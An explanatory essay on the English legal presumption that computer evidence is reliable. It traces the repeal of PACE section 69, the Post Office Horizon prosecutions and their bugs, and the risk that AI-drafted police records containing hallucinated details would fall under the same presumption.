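# The presumption that computer evidence is reliable: the Post Office Horizon scandal and AI-written police records

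## What is the presumption about computer evidence, and why does it matter for AI-written police records?

In criminal trials in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. This is a common law rule, made by judges rather than Parliament. Suppose an accounting program shows that a shop should have £10,000 more than anyone can find there, and the manager is accused of theft. The prosecutor can use the figure as evidence that the money is missing without having to prove that the program works. The manager then has to find some reason to doubt the program.

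Something very like this happened to hundreds of people who ran post offices, and the program was wrong. PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the government in 2025 that the justice system now also uses generative AI to produce witness statements and crime reports. Such a statement can help to convict somebody, just as an accounting figure can. But the presumption developed around much simpler machines. Its classic wording, quoted by the legal commentator David Allen Green, is that courts will presume "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time".

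### Section 69 was not the presumption

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) kept a computer-produced statement out of court unless whoever relied on it proved that no misuse of the computer had made the statement inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000, and the presumption that computers are reliable applied from then on. The repeal removed a protection for defendants. Accounts of this subject often confuse section 69 with the presumption, which wrongly suggests that the repeal helped defendants.

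Even careful writers blur this a little. Green describes section 69 as the same presumption in reverse, which is fair as a description of who had the burden of proof. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the rule, states that the presumption was introduced in 2000. Green writes that it returned that year, as an older common law rule that section 69 had displaced. His account better fits the official explanatory notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, which state that the repeal left computer evidence to "the ordinary law on evidence".

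The Post Office cases discredited the presumption, but it was still in place in May 2026. Introducing the call for evidence in January 2025, the justice minister Sarah Sackman summed the rule up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise, and wrote that the scandal had starkly exposed its limitations. In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have removed the presumption. The amendment's sponsor, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it at the end of the debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House he had the impression that the minister meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. The committee that writes those rules later approved draft changes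 on computer evidence and hearsay, but only for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate, according to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026).

### The legal terms

A court first decides whether it may consider a piece of evidence, which is called admissibility, and then how much to believe it, which is called weight. A judge might admit a blurred CCTV clip, for instance, and the jury might then decide that the face in it could be anybody's. Section 69 was a rule about admissibility that excluded a computer document unless there was proof that the computer worked. The presumption makes the document admissible without that proof. In practice it also gives the document considerable weight, because people tend to believe a figure they have no grounds to question.

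The law also distinguishes hearsay from real evidence. Hearsay is a statement made other than in oral evidence in the proceedings, which one side uses to prove the facts stated. An example is a letter saying "I saw him take the money" from a neighbour who never comes to court. Real evidence is an object or a machine's reading that the court treats as a direct trace of an event, such as an electronic lock's record of when a door opened. Courts are wary of hearsay because people lie and misremember, and the defence cannot cross-examine a letter. With the lock's record, the obvious worry is whether the lock was working, but courts presume that it was unless someone has evidence to doubt it.

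Computers produce both hearsay and evidence that is not hearsay. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most prosecutions in England and Wales, divides computer information into three categories in its guidance *Computer Records Evidence* (2017): results the computer has merely calculated, information its programmers set it to record, and information that a person entered, directly or indirectly, and the computer then recorded and processed. Only the third category counts as hearsay, which a court can admit only under an exception to the hearsay rule. The CPS last reviewed this guidance in June 2017, and it looks dated because a program that listens to a witness and then writes its own sentences about what the witness said does not fit neatly into any of the three categories.

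The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed matter. In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt, so a defendant charged with theft can say nothing and still be acquitted if the prosecution's evidence leaves the jury unsure. A rebuttable presumption is a fact that a court accepts until evidence displaces it. Green's example is a contract, which a court will take to be genuine unless someone shows that it is fake. Courts could hardly function without such presumptions. It would be impractical to have an engineer testify that a clock was working whenever a case depended on the time. In May 2026 the rule committee was worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked.

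On paper, a defendant needs less evidence to displace the presumption about computers than people often suppose. Both the Ministry of Justice and the notes to the 1999 Act say the defendant needs only evidence that the computer *may* not have been working. The side relying on the computer then has to prove that it was. Green sets the bar much higher, writing that the court will accept a shortfall as real unless the defendant can show that the computer "was not operating correctly". A handful of similar complaints from other branches might meet the official test, while proving an actual malfunction could require an expert and access to the source code.

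Baroness Chakrabarti nonetheless argued in an earlier debate, in February 2026, that the presumption has been "in effect reversing the criminal burden of proof in some cases", as Parallel Parliament records. The prosecution must still prove guilt, so the burden is not strictly reversed, but her qualifications "in effect" and "in some cases" are apt. The presumption avoids tedious testimony when a computer record is one item of evidence among many, but when the record is the only sign that a crime took place, presuming it correct comes uncomfortably close to presuming the defendant guilty. Green adds, rightly it seems, that a presumption stops being a convenience and causes injustice when the thing presumed is unrealistic or when it is unrealistic to expect anyone to rebut it.

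Whether the accused can realistically rebut the presumption depends heavily on disclosure, the prosecution's duty to give the defence material that might undermine its case or help the defence. Such material could include a software supplier's list of known faults, if the prosecution has it. The accused usually has no other way to learn of such a list. A shop manager can say that she did not take the money and that the figures looked odd, but the people who own or maintain the program generally hold the evidence that would make a court doubt it.

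### What Horizon was

Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, was the accounting system used in Post Office branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches under contract. When Horizon showed more cash and stock than a branch held, the Post Office treated the shortfall as money the sub-postmaster owed, and often as money the sub-postmaster had stolen. It brought many of the prosecutions itself. Courts convicted hundreds of people on figures that were false because of faults in Horizon. One of them, Seema Misra, was eight weeks pregnant when she went to prison on her son's tenth birthday, according to a speech Lord Arbuthnot gave in the House of Lords, published on Parallel Parliament. In 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament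 quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

The presumption was one of several causes of the Horizon scandal. Green, who has written at length about the law's share of the blame, sees the decisions of Post Office managers, their lawyers and people at Fujitsu as the main cause and the law's failure as a contributing one. If anything, he thinks the law's failure makes those people more culpable, because they knew or should have known how harshly the rules would affect a defendant.

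### What a large language model is, and why its text can be false

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on the text so far. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing. To draft a police report, someone might give it a transcript of the audio from an officer's body-worn camera and an instruction to write up the incident. The model calculates a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation a few thousand times until the report is finished. The pick often involves some chance, so the same transcript can produce two differently worded reports.

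Nothing in that loop checks the finished sentence against what happened. The model produces a sentence because it is a likely continuation, and likely sentences are mostly true, particularly when the model has a good transcript. Developers also train models to stick to their sources, and the best current ones usually do. Problems arise when the source lacks detail. For example, a recording might capture a man muttering unintelligibly and the bang of a door blown shut by the wind. In many written accounts of doorstep arguments, somebody slams the door in anger, so the draft may say that the man slammed it. A statement in an LLM's output that the source material does not support is called a hallucination.

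A reader has little chance of spotting an invented sentence in an AI-written police record from the prose. The faults in a bad photocopy or a garbled printout are visible, but an invented sentence has the same grammar and assured tone as the accurate ones around it, because the same process produced them all. In the transcript on Westminster Brief, one of the peers supporting the March 2026 amendment asks how anyone will teach the legal profession about the amount of information that "seems plausible but is false".

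The Ministry of Justice suggested in 2025 that any reform of the presumption should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and video. PROBabLE Futures (2025) made much the same distinction in its reply, between the direct output of a computer process and a recording of human action. The reform would therefore cover a report that an LLM writes from body-worn video, but not the video itself. This is only a proposal about future law, and it does not settle how the existing presumption treats such a report.

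### Three questions

Arguments about computer evidence tend to run together three separate questions:

- Did the machine run as designed?
- Is this particular output true?
- Can the person it harms test it?

For a simple device, the distinction hardly matters. If a shop's till adds correctly and the cashier has keyed in the right prices, the total is right, and anyone who doubts it can add up the receipt. The presumption covers only whether the machine was working, but for a till, that is nearly all a court needs to know.

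Horizon failed on all three. The software had faults, the faults produced false shortfalls, and the sub-postmasters could not get the information that would have revealed the faults. The phrase "working properly" is ambiguous, since a computer that correctly executes faulty code is arguably working properly. Still, with the fault records and a competent expert, a defendant could in principle have shown the court that the system was not doing what its makers meant it to do.

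An LLM can write a false sentence while running exactly as designed. There may be no bug behind the sentence about the slammed door, and no error message or entry in a fault log. The presumption invites a defendant to look for evidence of a malfunction, but she may find none because there was none, even though the sentence is false. Section 69 would not obviously have helped her either, since a prosecutor could have proved that the computer was operating properly without proving much about the door. PROBabLE Futures calls both section 69 and the presumption outdated, and on this point that seems correct, because both depend on whether the machine was working properly.

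The accused's protection then depends mostly on whether she can test the output. If the original recording survives, her lawyer can play it and hear that nobody slammed anything. If it does not, the only remaining check may be the memory of an officer who has since read and signed the draft. She would also need to know that an LLM had written the report, which need not be labelled as such. The peer who spoke of plausible falsehoods had asked the minister a moment earlier how a person caught by "a glitch or misinformation" could make her case without proper access to the system it came from.

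## What did section 69 require, and why was it repealed?

Until its repeal, section 69(1) of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* set three conditions for using a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence. The side relying on the statement had to show that:

- there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement inaccurate because of improper use of the computer;
- the computer was operating properly at all material times or, if not, the fault had made no difference to how it produced the document or to whether the contents were accurate;
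- the statement met any relevant conditions in rules of court.

The condition about rules of court had no practical effect. The law lecturer Amanda Hoey (1996) noted in *Analysis of The Police and Criminal Evidence Act, s.69* that nobody had yet made any.

The Law Commission's consultation paper *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995) describes how section 69 worked. The Commission is the official body that reviews the law and recommends changes to it. Both the prosecution and the defence had to meet the section's conditions. The prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were met, while a defendant who wanted to use, say, her bank's records presumably had to prove this only on the balance of probabilities. If the sides disagreed about whether the conditions were met, the judge held a trial within the trial to decide.

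When several computers had produced the evidence, whoever relied on it had to prove that each one was reliable. The prosecution failed to do this in *R v Cochrane*, a case about withdrawals from a cash machine. The machine paid out only if a mainframe elsewhere matched the number the customer keyed in with the number the bank held. The prosecution offered no evidence that the mainframe was working, so the appeal court overturned the conviction.

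A party could use either a certificate or a witness to prove that a computer was working properly. The certificate had to identify the document, describe how the computer had produced it and be signed by someone "occupying a responsible position in relation to the operation of the computer". That person had to vouch for the computer only to the best of their knowledge and belief. The court could require a witness as well, but the witness could repeat what other people had said about the computer. The Commission found this perplexing, since witnesses were supposedly called because they knew the computer.

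Section 69 also had a large gap, because it applied only when a party put the document itself in evidence. In *R v Golizadeh*, a machine analysed a brown substance and printed a pattern, from which an expert concluded that the substance was opium. The prosecution relied on the expert's opinion rather than the printout, so it did not have to prove that the machine worked. In *Sophocleous v Ringer*, an analyst looked at a computer's graph of a driver's blood alcohol to refresh her memory, and section 69 did not apply there either.

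### Watches, speedometers and breath machines

Courts had long accepted readings from simpler devices, such as watches and scales, without proof that they worked. But in 1938 an appeal court let off a speeding driver because nobody had tested the police car's speedometer. Courts changed course in 1950 with *Nicholas v Penny*. Lord Goddard saw no difference in principle between a watch and a speedometer. He also remarked that an error of 10 mph, the amount by which the driver had allegedly exceeded the limit, would be considerable.

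Stephen Mason collects these cases in his chapter of the University of London Press' *Electronic Evidence and Electronic Signatures*. He also quotes an Australian judge, Travers J, who explained in the 1960s that people's continued reliance on watches and speedometers is some proof that these devices are useful. Mason objects that judges used "common use" and "ordinary experience" in place of scientific evidence. They did, but this reasoning is reasonable for a watch, because people often compare their watches with other clocks and soon notice a bad one. The argument is weaker for less familiar devices.

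*Castle v Cross* (1984) concerned the Intoximeter, a computerised machine that measures the alcohol in a driver's breath. The court treated its reading as real evidence and approved the classic wording of the presumption about "mechanical instruments" from the textbook *Phipson*. Another textbook, *Cross*, limited the presumption to kinds of instrument commonly known to be in working order more often than not. The judges believed the two books stated the same principle, but the wording they approved left out this limit, and they did not consider whether it was common knowledge that Intoximeters usually work. The omission seems to have been important, because the limit tied the presumption to people's experience of a device.

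Parliament passed section 69 in the same year. For some time afterwards, the Court of Appeal held that it applied only to hearsay. In *R v Spiby*, for example, prosecutors used a Cherbourg hotel's computer log of outgoing telephone calls to link the accused to a drug smuggler staying there. No one had typed in the calls, so the court treated the log as real evidence rather than hearsay and presumed that the computer had been working.

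### The store detective and the till rolls

The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected that approach in *Regina -v- Shephard*, decided in 1992 but usually cited as 1993, the date of its law report. The defendant had £78.36 worth of Marks & Spencer goods in her car, including a joint of beef priced at £12.57, and no receipt. She said she had bought everything at the St Albans branch. A store detective checked that day's till rolls and found no trace of the product codes on the clothes, no food item at £12.57 and no group of prices that matched the rest of the food. The detective said the central computer connected to the tills had given no trouble, but she did not claim to understand it technically. The jury convicted the defendant.

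Lord Griffiths widened section 69 but also made it easier to satisfy. He held that it covered every document a computer produced, hearsay or not, and that it required evidence that the computer was reliable, so the presumption was not enough. But the store detective could give that evidence in the witness box, where the defence could cross-examine her, even though she was not responsible for the computer and so could not have signed a certificate. Lord Griffiths suspected that it would "very rarely be necessary to call an expert" and that in most cases it would be enough to call someone who knew what the computer was required to do and could say that it was doing it properly.

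Michael Turner, a forensic computer examiner, was appalled. In letters to the computing and legal press, including *A case for reconsideration*, Turner (1993) wrote that the Lords had removed a well-balanced set of hurdles. He predicted that the law would now follow the dictum "it's been printed by a computer, so it must be true", and that defence lawyers would have to bring in their own experts whenever they had reason to question a document.

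The ruling is defensible for a shop till, because anyone who works with one can see roughly whether it prints what the assistant keys in. But the same test applied to computers of every size, and the daily user of a large system sees only what appears on the screen. In 1994, in *Darby v DPP*, a court accepted a police officer's word that his speed-measuring device was working, because he was trained and experienced in using it.

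### The slow clock

The House of Lords case *DPP v McKeown* (1997) involved a trivial fault, an inaccurate clock on a breath-test machine. According to the judgment, police in Widnes arrested Sharon McKeown for driving erratically late on 21 July 1992 and took her to the station for a breath test. The sergeant's watch showed 00:13, but the Intoximeter's clock showed 23:00. An hour of the difference arose because the machine was set to Greenwich Mean Time in summer. Nobody could explain the other 13 minutes. The machine measured 78 microgrammes of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath in both her samples, against a limit of 35. The sergeant tested it before and after with air containing a measured quantity of alcohol, and it passed both times. A director of its supplier stated that the clock was not connected to the circuitry that analysed alcohol.

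The Divisional Court nevertheless quashed the conviction, ruling that the prosecution could not prove the computer had been operating properly. Hoey reasonably called the outcome "quite absurd". In February 1997 the Lords reversed the decision. Lord Hoffmann held that a malfunction mattered only if it affected how the computer processed, stored or retrieved the information used to produce the statement in evidence.

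However, he went further than a case about a slow clock required. The Independent's law report, *Computer evidence not vitiated by faulty clock* (1997), records his view that prosecutors could satisfy section 69 without showing that the statement was probably true. Its truth was a question of weight for the magistrates or jury. Section 69 required only positive evidence that the computer had properly handled whatever information it received. The sergeant's certificate, given to the best of his knowledge and belief, was enough unless other evidence contradicted it.

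By 1997, a police sergeant could satisfy section 69 by signing a form, and a defendant who wanted to exclude the printout needed contrary evidence. This was fairly close to the presumption. The only remaining safeguard was that a named person had to vouch for the machine and might have to answer questions about it. James Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, concludes that *Shephard* had already made the section ineffective. This is slightly too strong, given what happened in *Cochrane*, but the section posed little risk to prosecutors who took some care.

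### The Law Commission's reasons

The Commission's main complaint in 1995 was that section 69 took a great deal of effort and tested the wrong thing. Its best example was *Newbury and Teal*, a five-week trial at Isleworth Crown Court. The prosecution's evidence came from three types of computer, which turned out during the trial to be linked to machines in four English towns or cities and one in Oklahoma. The court spent 15 to 20 hours on section 69. The Commission wrote that this time would not have been wasted if it had established the quality of the evidence, but that section 69 did not appear to serve that purpose.

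Networks like this also made it hard for anyone to certify a computer honestly. The Commission quoted Stephen Castell, a computing consultant who had studied the subject for the Treasury, as saying that it was becoming impractical to examine "all the intricacies of computer operation". It also quoted a 1982 book by the barrister Alistair Kelman and the computer specialist Richard Sizer, who doubted that the manager of a large system could know enough about it to state as fact that it was working. Sometimes the person who wanted to use a document had only received it and knew nothing about the computer it came from.

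The Commission also relied on a remark by Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, that most computer errors are either "immediately detectable" or caused by entering wrong data. If he was right, section 69 made the parties prove that the computer worked when the more likely problem was that someone had entered the wrong data. The Commission added that people had told it this sometimes happened, which is weak evidence. *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues, 2020) later answered this part of the argument.

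The Commission also worried that defence lawyers were raising "smoke-screens". A barrister could cross-examine a prosecution witness for hours about how computers in general can fail, and might leave a juror with a reasonable doubt unrelated to the document in the case. The Commission preferred to admit the document and let the parties argue about its weight, as courts already did without any special rule in Scotland, New Zealand, the United States, Canada and parts of Australia.

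The paper considered whether this would be unfair to defendants, who would often not know whether someone else's computer had been working months or years earlier. It answered that the defence could apply for disclosure, and that if the prosecution did not have the information either, the judge could exclude the evidence as unfair under section 78 of the same Act. The paper offered readers two options, to leave section 69 alone or to repeal it and rely on the presumption. It did not discuss replacing section 69 with a better test.

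Most of those who replied on the point favoured repeal. Several were large organisations that prosecuted people or supplied records to those who did, including the Inland Revenue, BT, the CPS and the Post Office. Post Office Ltd (1995) described section 69 as "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Christie quotes its explanation that a sub-postmaster was often the only person who used the branch's computer, and so often the only one who could give the evidence section 69 required. Christie regards this as astonishing ignorance about complex software. *Shephard* leads to the same difficulty, because if the proper witness to a computer's reliability is the person who uses it every day, the proper witness in a one-person branch is the defendant.

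In its final report in 1997, the Commission recommended repeal without replacement. It thought the strongest objection came from David Ormerod, then a law lecturer at Nottingham, who cited a ruling that courts will not presume facts central to an offence. The Commission replied, as Christie explains, that courts had often let a breath machine's reading prove the central fact in a drink-driving case, and that the ruling was about whether officials had acted lawfully, not whether machines had worked. This is a reasonable reading of the precedents. But the Commission had introduced the presumption that machines work properly as an instance of the presumption that officials act lawfully. Once it accepted that the two were distinct, it needed another reason to extend the presumption about machines to large computer systems, and it offered little beyond more cases about breath machines. Christie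 counts eight mentions of problems with drink-driving evidence in the report and one use of the word "software".

### What the experts had written

Christie, who writes on software testing and IT audit, read the works the Commission had cited and found that they argued for something else.

Tapper made his remark about computer errors in a 1991 article, while criticising the rule for civil cases. He thought that rule "quite extraordinarily lax" because it let in computer records even if whoever supplied the information had no personal knowledge of its truth. The Commission used his complaint that the civil rule was too loose as a reason to loosen the criminal one. Elsewhere, Tapper quoted with approval American decisions that required the prosecution to give the defence the computer program in good time before trial. The Commission also took its point about people who merely receive documents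 from a passage of his on civil cases, in an article where he described the position in criminal cases as "satisfactory".

Christie also criticizes the remark itself. Errors that anyone can spot at once don't end up in court, because somebody corrects them first. Even if most of the rest are typing mistakes, a few hidden faults can cause most of the harm.

Kelman and Sizer had proposed a stricter test than section 69. The person in charge of a computer would swear a seven-part statement covering, among other things, their own qualifications, the testing of any custom-written software, the procedures for logging updates, and how the printout was produced. An organisation could keep the first six parts on file and add the seventh when a case arose. Castell wanted the government to consider repealing section 69, but "not in isolation". He recommended a new official body to set standards for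 designing and managing computer systems, so that courts would have some reason to trust them. Christie compares the Commission to a shopkeeper who is advised to replace weak locks with strong ones but only removes the weak ones.

The Commission's three main sources on computers were Castell, Kelman and Tapper. Castell and Kelman both told Christie that the Commission had misrepresented them. Christie argues from Tapper's published articles that it misrepresented him too, with support from Dinah Rose KC, a barrister who read the 1991 article and concluded that Tapper was advocating the opposite of a presumption of accuracy.

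The quotations support Christie's central point, but they do not show that the experts wanted to keep section 69 as it was. Castell recommended considering its repeal. Tapper, in a passage that the Commission quoted at length, thought it wrong in principle to exclude computer records by a blanket rule, and said that countries without one managed perfectly well. The Commission could fairly cite both men against section 69, but not in support of putting nothing in its place, and a reader of its two papers would not have learned that they had proposed anything else. Christie also believes that the Commission had wanted repeal from the start and that "no other conclusion is credible", but this is a guess about motive. Lawyers with a poor grasp of a technical subject could have made the same mistakes in good faith, and Christie gives plenty of evidence that these lawyers had a poor grasp of this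 one.

Hoey made the best case for repeal in 1996, and it does not depend on the disputed quotations. She argued that people can alter or damage paper records too, yet a court will admit a ledger and then hear argument about whether to believe it. She knew of no tangible evidence that computer records were any less accurate. Section 69 could exclude a breath reading that nobody seriously doubted, as it did in *McKeown* before the Lords intervened. It could also let in a doubtful record if someone familiar with the computer was willing to vouch for it. Defendants could be obstructed as well, since an innocent person might need a record from a company that had no interest in helping her.

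This is a persuasive argument against section 69 but a much weaker one for the presumption. Treating a printout like a ledger would mean admitting it and then weighing everything that bears on its accuracy, without first assuming that the bookkeeping was sound. The Barrister's *Evidence from computers* makes the same objection, calling the presumption "a privilege rarely accorded other species of hearsay evidence".

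Section 69 was also not quite as useless as the Commission supposed. In 1998 Kelman warned in the *Law Society Gazette* that its repeal would have very serious consequences. He quoted Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, who believed that many if not most successful challenges to computer evidence had depended on it. In *R v Munden*, one of Anderson's examples, a court convicted a police officer of attempting to defraud his bank after he told it that money was missing from his account. The prosecution failed on appeal when the bank refused to supply evidence to support its claims about its computers.

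### How the presumption works now

The government accepted the Commission's advice. The Home Office minister Lord Williams of Mostyn called the report thorough and comprehensive, and welcomed the prospect that courts could admit more evidence (Hansard, *HL Deb 17 December 1998 vol 595 c184WA*, 1998). A Commons committee discussed the repeal in June 1999. Christie describes the tone as jocular and notes that the members discussed only the admissibility of computer evidence, not whether it was reliable. Section 60 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 abolished section 69, with effect from 2000.

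Section 60 did not lay down how to rebut the common law presumption that then applied. In a prosecution, a disputed printout goes through these steps:

1. The prosecution puts the printout in evidence. If it is hearsay, it must still fall within an exception to the hearsay rule, but the court presumes that the computer was working.
2. The defence can point to evidence that the computer may not have been working properly.
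3. If it does, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was working.

The effect of the presumption depends almost entirely on how much evidence the defence needs at the second step. In a passage of its 1997 report that Mason quotes in *Counsel* magazine, the Commission asked how realistic it was to expect such evidence from a defendant "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". It answered that courts could not require more from a party than someone in that position could be expected to produce, so it could "take very little" to rebut the presumption. It believed that nobody would be convicted merely for lacking evidence of a malfunction that they were in no position to produce.

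Some case law supports this generous view. In *Cracknell v Willis* (1988), a House of Lords case, Lord Griffiths accepted that a driver could challenge a breath machine without direct evidence of a fault. She could give evidence of how much she had drunk and of her condition when the police arrested her. If that evidence put the machine's reliability in question, the magistrates had to be satisfied that they could rely on the reading. He also expected them to remember that the law presumed the machine to be reliable.

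Other drivers have found the presumption harder to rebut. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Hill* (1991), magistrates concluded that an Intoximeter must have been faulty, but an appeal court held that the evidence did not justify this. The judges pointed out that believing the driver would mean accepting that the roadside testing device had been faulty too. In *Scheiner v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2006), after the repeal, a driver relied on the risk that mobile phones might interfere with a breath machine. The manufacturer's own instructions recognised this risk, and the driver argued that the prosecution had to show that a phone could never affect the result. The judge likened this to an argument that the House of Lords had dismissed as fallacious in 1970.

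Drink-driving law has its own detailed rules, so these decisions do not settle how courts should treat other kinds of computer. But they suggest that showing that a type of machine can go wrong may not be enough, and that a defendant may need evidence pointing to a fault on the occasion in question. Such evidence may be harder to find for someone accused on the basis of an accounting program's figures, who may know only that they look wrong, than for a driver, who knows what she drank.

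Mason accepts that the threshold is low in principle, but he thinks defendants cannot overcome the practical difficulties and cost. The Commission gave an assurance that very little evidence would be enough, but it was predicting how judges would behave, and Parliament did not write the assurance into the Act. In May 2022, more than two years after the High Court found that bugs in Horizon caused shortfalls, a justice minister told the Commons that the government had no plans to review the presumption, partly because it was rebuttable.

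## How did Horizon's figures come to convict people?

Horizon recorded every transaction at a branch and used these records to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The sub-postmaster counted the cash each day and declared the total. At the end of each trading period, which lasted a week at first and later four or five weeks, she had to complete a statement of the branch's accounts before she could start the next period. If Horizon's total was higher than what the branch held, she had to make up the difference with her own money or through deductions from her pay.

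*Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal judgment that quashed the first large group of convictions, describes how a shortfall led to a criminal charge. Sub-postmasters could not dispute a figure within Horizon. They could ring a helpline, but the Post Office still treated the shortfall as an undisputed debt and at most offered them a year to pay it off.

The Post Office also overstated what sub-postmasters owed. Its own lawyers read the contract as making them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and for any losses their assistants caused, but its letters demanded payment for every loss. A shortfall that existed only in the software was not caused by anyone's carelessness and, strictly speaking, was not a loss. Mr Justice Fraser, who heard the sub-postmasters' civil case, called one such demand "oppressive behaviour". Sub-postmasters who received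 these demands believed they had to pay or lose their branches.

Some subpostmasters paid the shortfalls with savings or loans. Others declared cash they did not have, so that the accounts would balance and the branch could go on trading. Della Robinson and her partner covered the losses until they could no longer afford to, and she then entered the missing amounts as damaged banknotes. A false declaration like this can amount to the crime of false accounting, and it makes an innocent person look as if she is hiding a theft.

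For most defendants, the prosecution began when Post Office auditors counted the cash and found less than Horizon showed. Investigators then questioned the sub-postmaster or her staff. Two investigators asked Tracy Felstead, "can you demonstrate how you did not steal the money?" A jury convicted her of theft and false accounting in 2002, and the judge sentenced her, at 19, to six months in a young offender institution.

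### Bugs and remote access

Mr Justice Fraser dealt with the individual bugs in the High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019). Three of them produced false figures, each in a different way.

The Callendar Square bug, named after a branch in Falkirk, could make Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing. In the original version of Horizon, each counter in a branch kept its own copy of the branch's records, and a program called Riposte copied new entries between counters. Sometimes a counter stopped receiving these updates. Suppose a clerk moves £1,000 from one till to another and accepts the transfer on a working counter. A counter that missed the update still lists the transfer as waiting, so someone accepts it again there. Horizon's records now include an extra £1,000 that never existed, and the next balance shows a £1,000 shortfall. Nobody has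 typed a wrong amount, and both entries look like ordinary transfers. Fujitsu fixed the fault in 2006, about six years after Horizon reached most branches.

The Dalmellington bug affected Horizon Online, the version that replaced the original in 2010. It arose when staff recorded a delivery of cash to an outreach branch, a part-time service for a small community. The screen should have closed once the clerk pressed Enter, but sometimes it stayed open, and each further press recorded the delivery again. At Dalmellington in Ayrshire in 2015, Horizon recorded a delivery of £8,000 four times. Its records therefore showed £32,000, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu found more than a hundred duplicated deliveries over the previous five years. Staff or the Post Office had corrected most of them at the time.

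The receipts and payments mismatch bug hid discrepancies from branches. If a branch had a surplus or shortfall at the end of a trading period, Horizon Online gave the user the option of moving it into a holding account. If the user pressed Cancel and then carried on closing the period, the discrepancy disappeared from the branch's accounts but stayed in the Post Office's central records. The branch appeared to balance, but the sub-postmaster could lose a surplus or later face a demand for a shortfall that her accounts did not show.

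At a meeting, Fujitsu and Post Office staff considered a 2010 note which said that this bug was affecting about 40 branches and that nobody had told the branches. One risk it listed was that the bug "could provide branches ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". The first of its three proposed remedies was for Fujitsu to enter a correcting figure into each branch's account by hand, which the note warned could lead to questions about "tampering".

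Fujitsu had remote access to branch accounts. Mr Justice Fraser found that its staff could insert, edit or delete transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that an inserted transaction would look as though the sub-postmaster had made it. This undermined the prosecutions even if nobody at Fujitsu acted dishonestly, because prosecutors presented the accounts as a record of what people in the branch had done when Fujitsu staff could have made some of the entries.

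Sub-postmasters had reported strange figures from the start. Around 2000, several complained of "phantom sales" that no one had made, and Royal Mail's own engineers saw such transactions appear at one branch. Fujitsu still attributed them to user error, a conclusion Mr Justice Fraser called "simply and entirely unsupportable". Another witness, who trained other sub-postmasters for the Post Office, described moving £2,000 between two terminals in the usual way and watching it disappear from the system. The Post Office told the court in 2019 that this could not have happened, but the judge believed the trainer.

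### Guilty pleas

Many defendants pleaded guilty and never had a trial. The Post Office typically charged a sub-postmaster with both theft and false accounting, and often dropped the theft charge if she admitted false accounting. Her lawyers are likely to have told her that courts often imprison people who steal from an employer and that a guilty plea would help her. She had usually made the false declarations, and she could not explain the shortfall.

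Josephine Hamilton, after whom the appeal is named, pleaded guilty to 14 counts of false accounting in 2007. Although its own investigator had reported that there was no evidence of theft, the Post Office kept the theft charge in reserve until she repaid £36,644.89. It also told her lawyers that it would not accept a plea that blamed the computer. Hughie Thomas, a sub-postmaster in Wales, could plead guilty to false accounting only if he accepted that Horizon was "working perfectly". He went to prison for covering up a shortfall that may never have existed. The Post Office imposed similar conditions on Allison Henderson and Alison Hall.

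The Post Office conceded on appeal that these conditions were improper. Once it had dropped the theft charge, it had no basis for stopping a defendant from saying that the money had never been missing. The conditions also kept complaints about Horizon out of court. In January 2012, somebody at the Post Office assured its board that the business had won every prosecution that relied on Horizon's integrity. That record was weak evidence that Horizon was reliable, because it included people whom the Post Office had forbidden to say otherwise.

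### Seema Misra's trial

Seema Misra contested her theft charge with the help of an expert witness but was convicted. She had become sub-postmistress at West Byfleet in Surrey in 2005. She later said that discrepancies appeared on every day of her training there, although the trainer watched each transaction. In the second week, the branch was about £200 short. The trainer rang the helpline, and following its instructions doubled the shortfall.

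In January 2008 auditors found a shortfall of £74,609.84. Misra admitted entering false cash figures, pleaded guilty to six counts of false accounting and denied theft. At first she blamed thefts by her staff. She did not raise Horizon until May 2009, when her first trial was about to begin, and the judge halted it. She then argued that staff had stolen some of the money and that faults in Horizon had made the losses worse. A jury may well have distrusted the change. But she could not examine how Horizon worked, and theft was a natural explanation because she assumed, as nearly everyone did, that the computer calculated correctly.

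Her lawyers asked repeatedly for material about Horizon. In August 2009 Post Office staff objected to a request for Horizon data because their contract with Fujitsu limited the number of requests each year and extra ones would be expensive. The defence eventually received some of the underlying records of what staff had keyed in. But the records were filtered and did not cover the whole period of the charge, and nobody at the Post Office had searched them for bugs or signs of theft. The official responsible for disclosure classified an article about Horizon's integrity as sensitive because the defence could use it "to blame Horizon system for loss". This did no damage, since the defence had supplied the article, but it showed a clear misunderstanding of the official's job.

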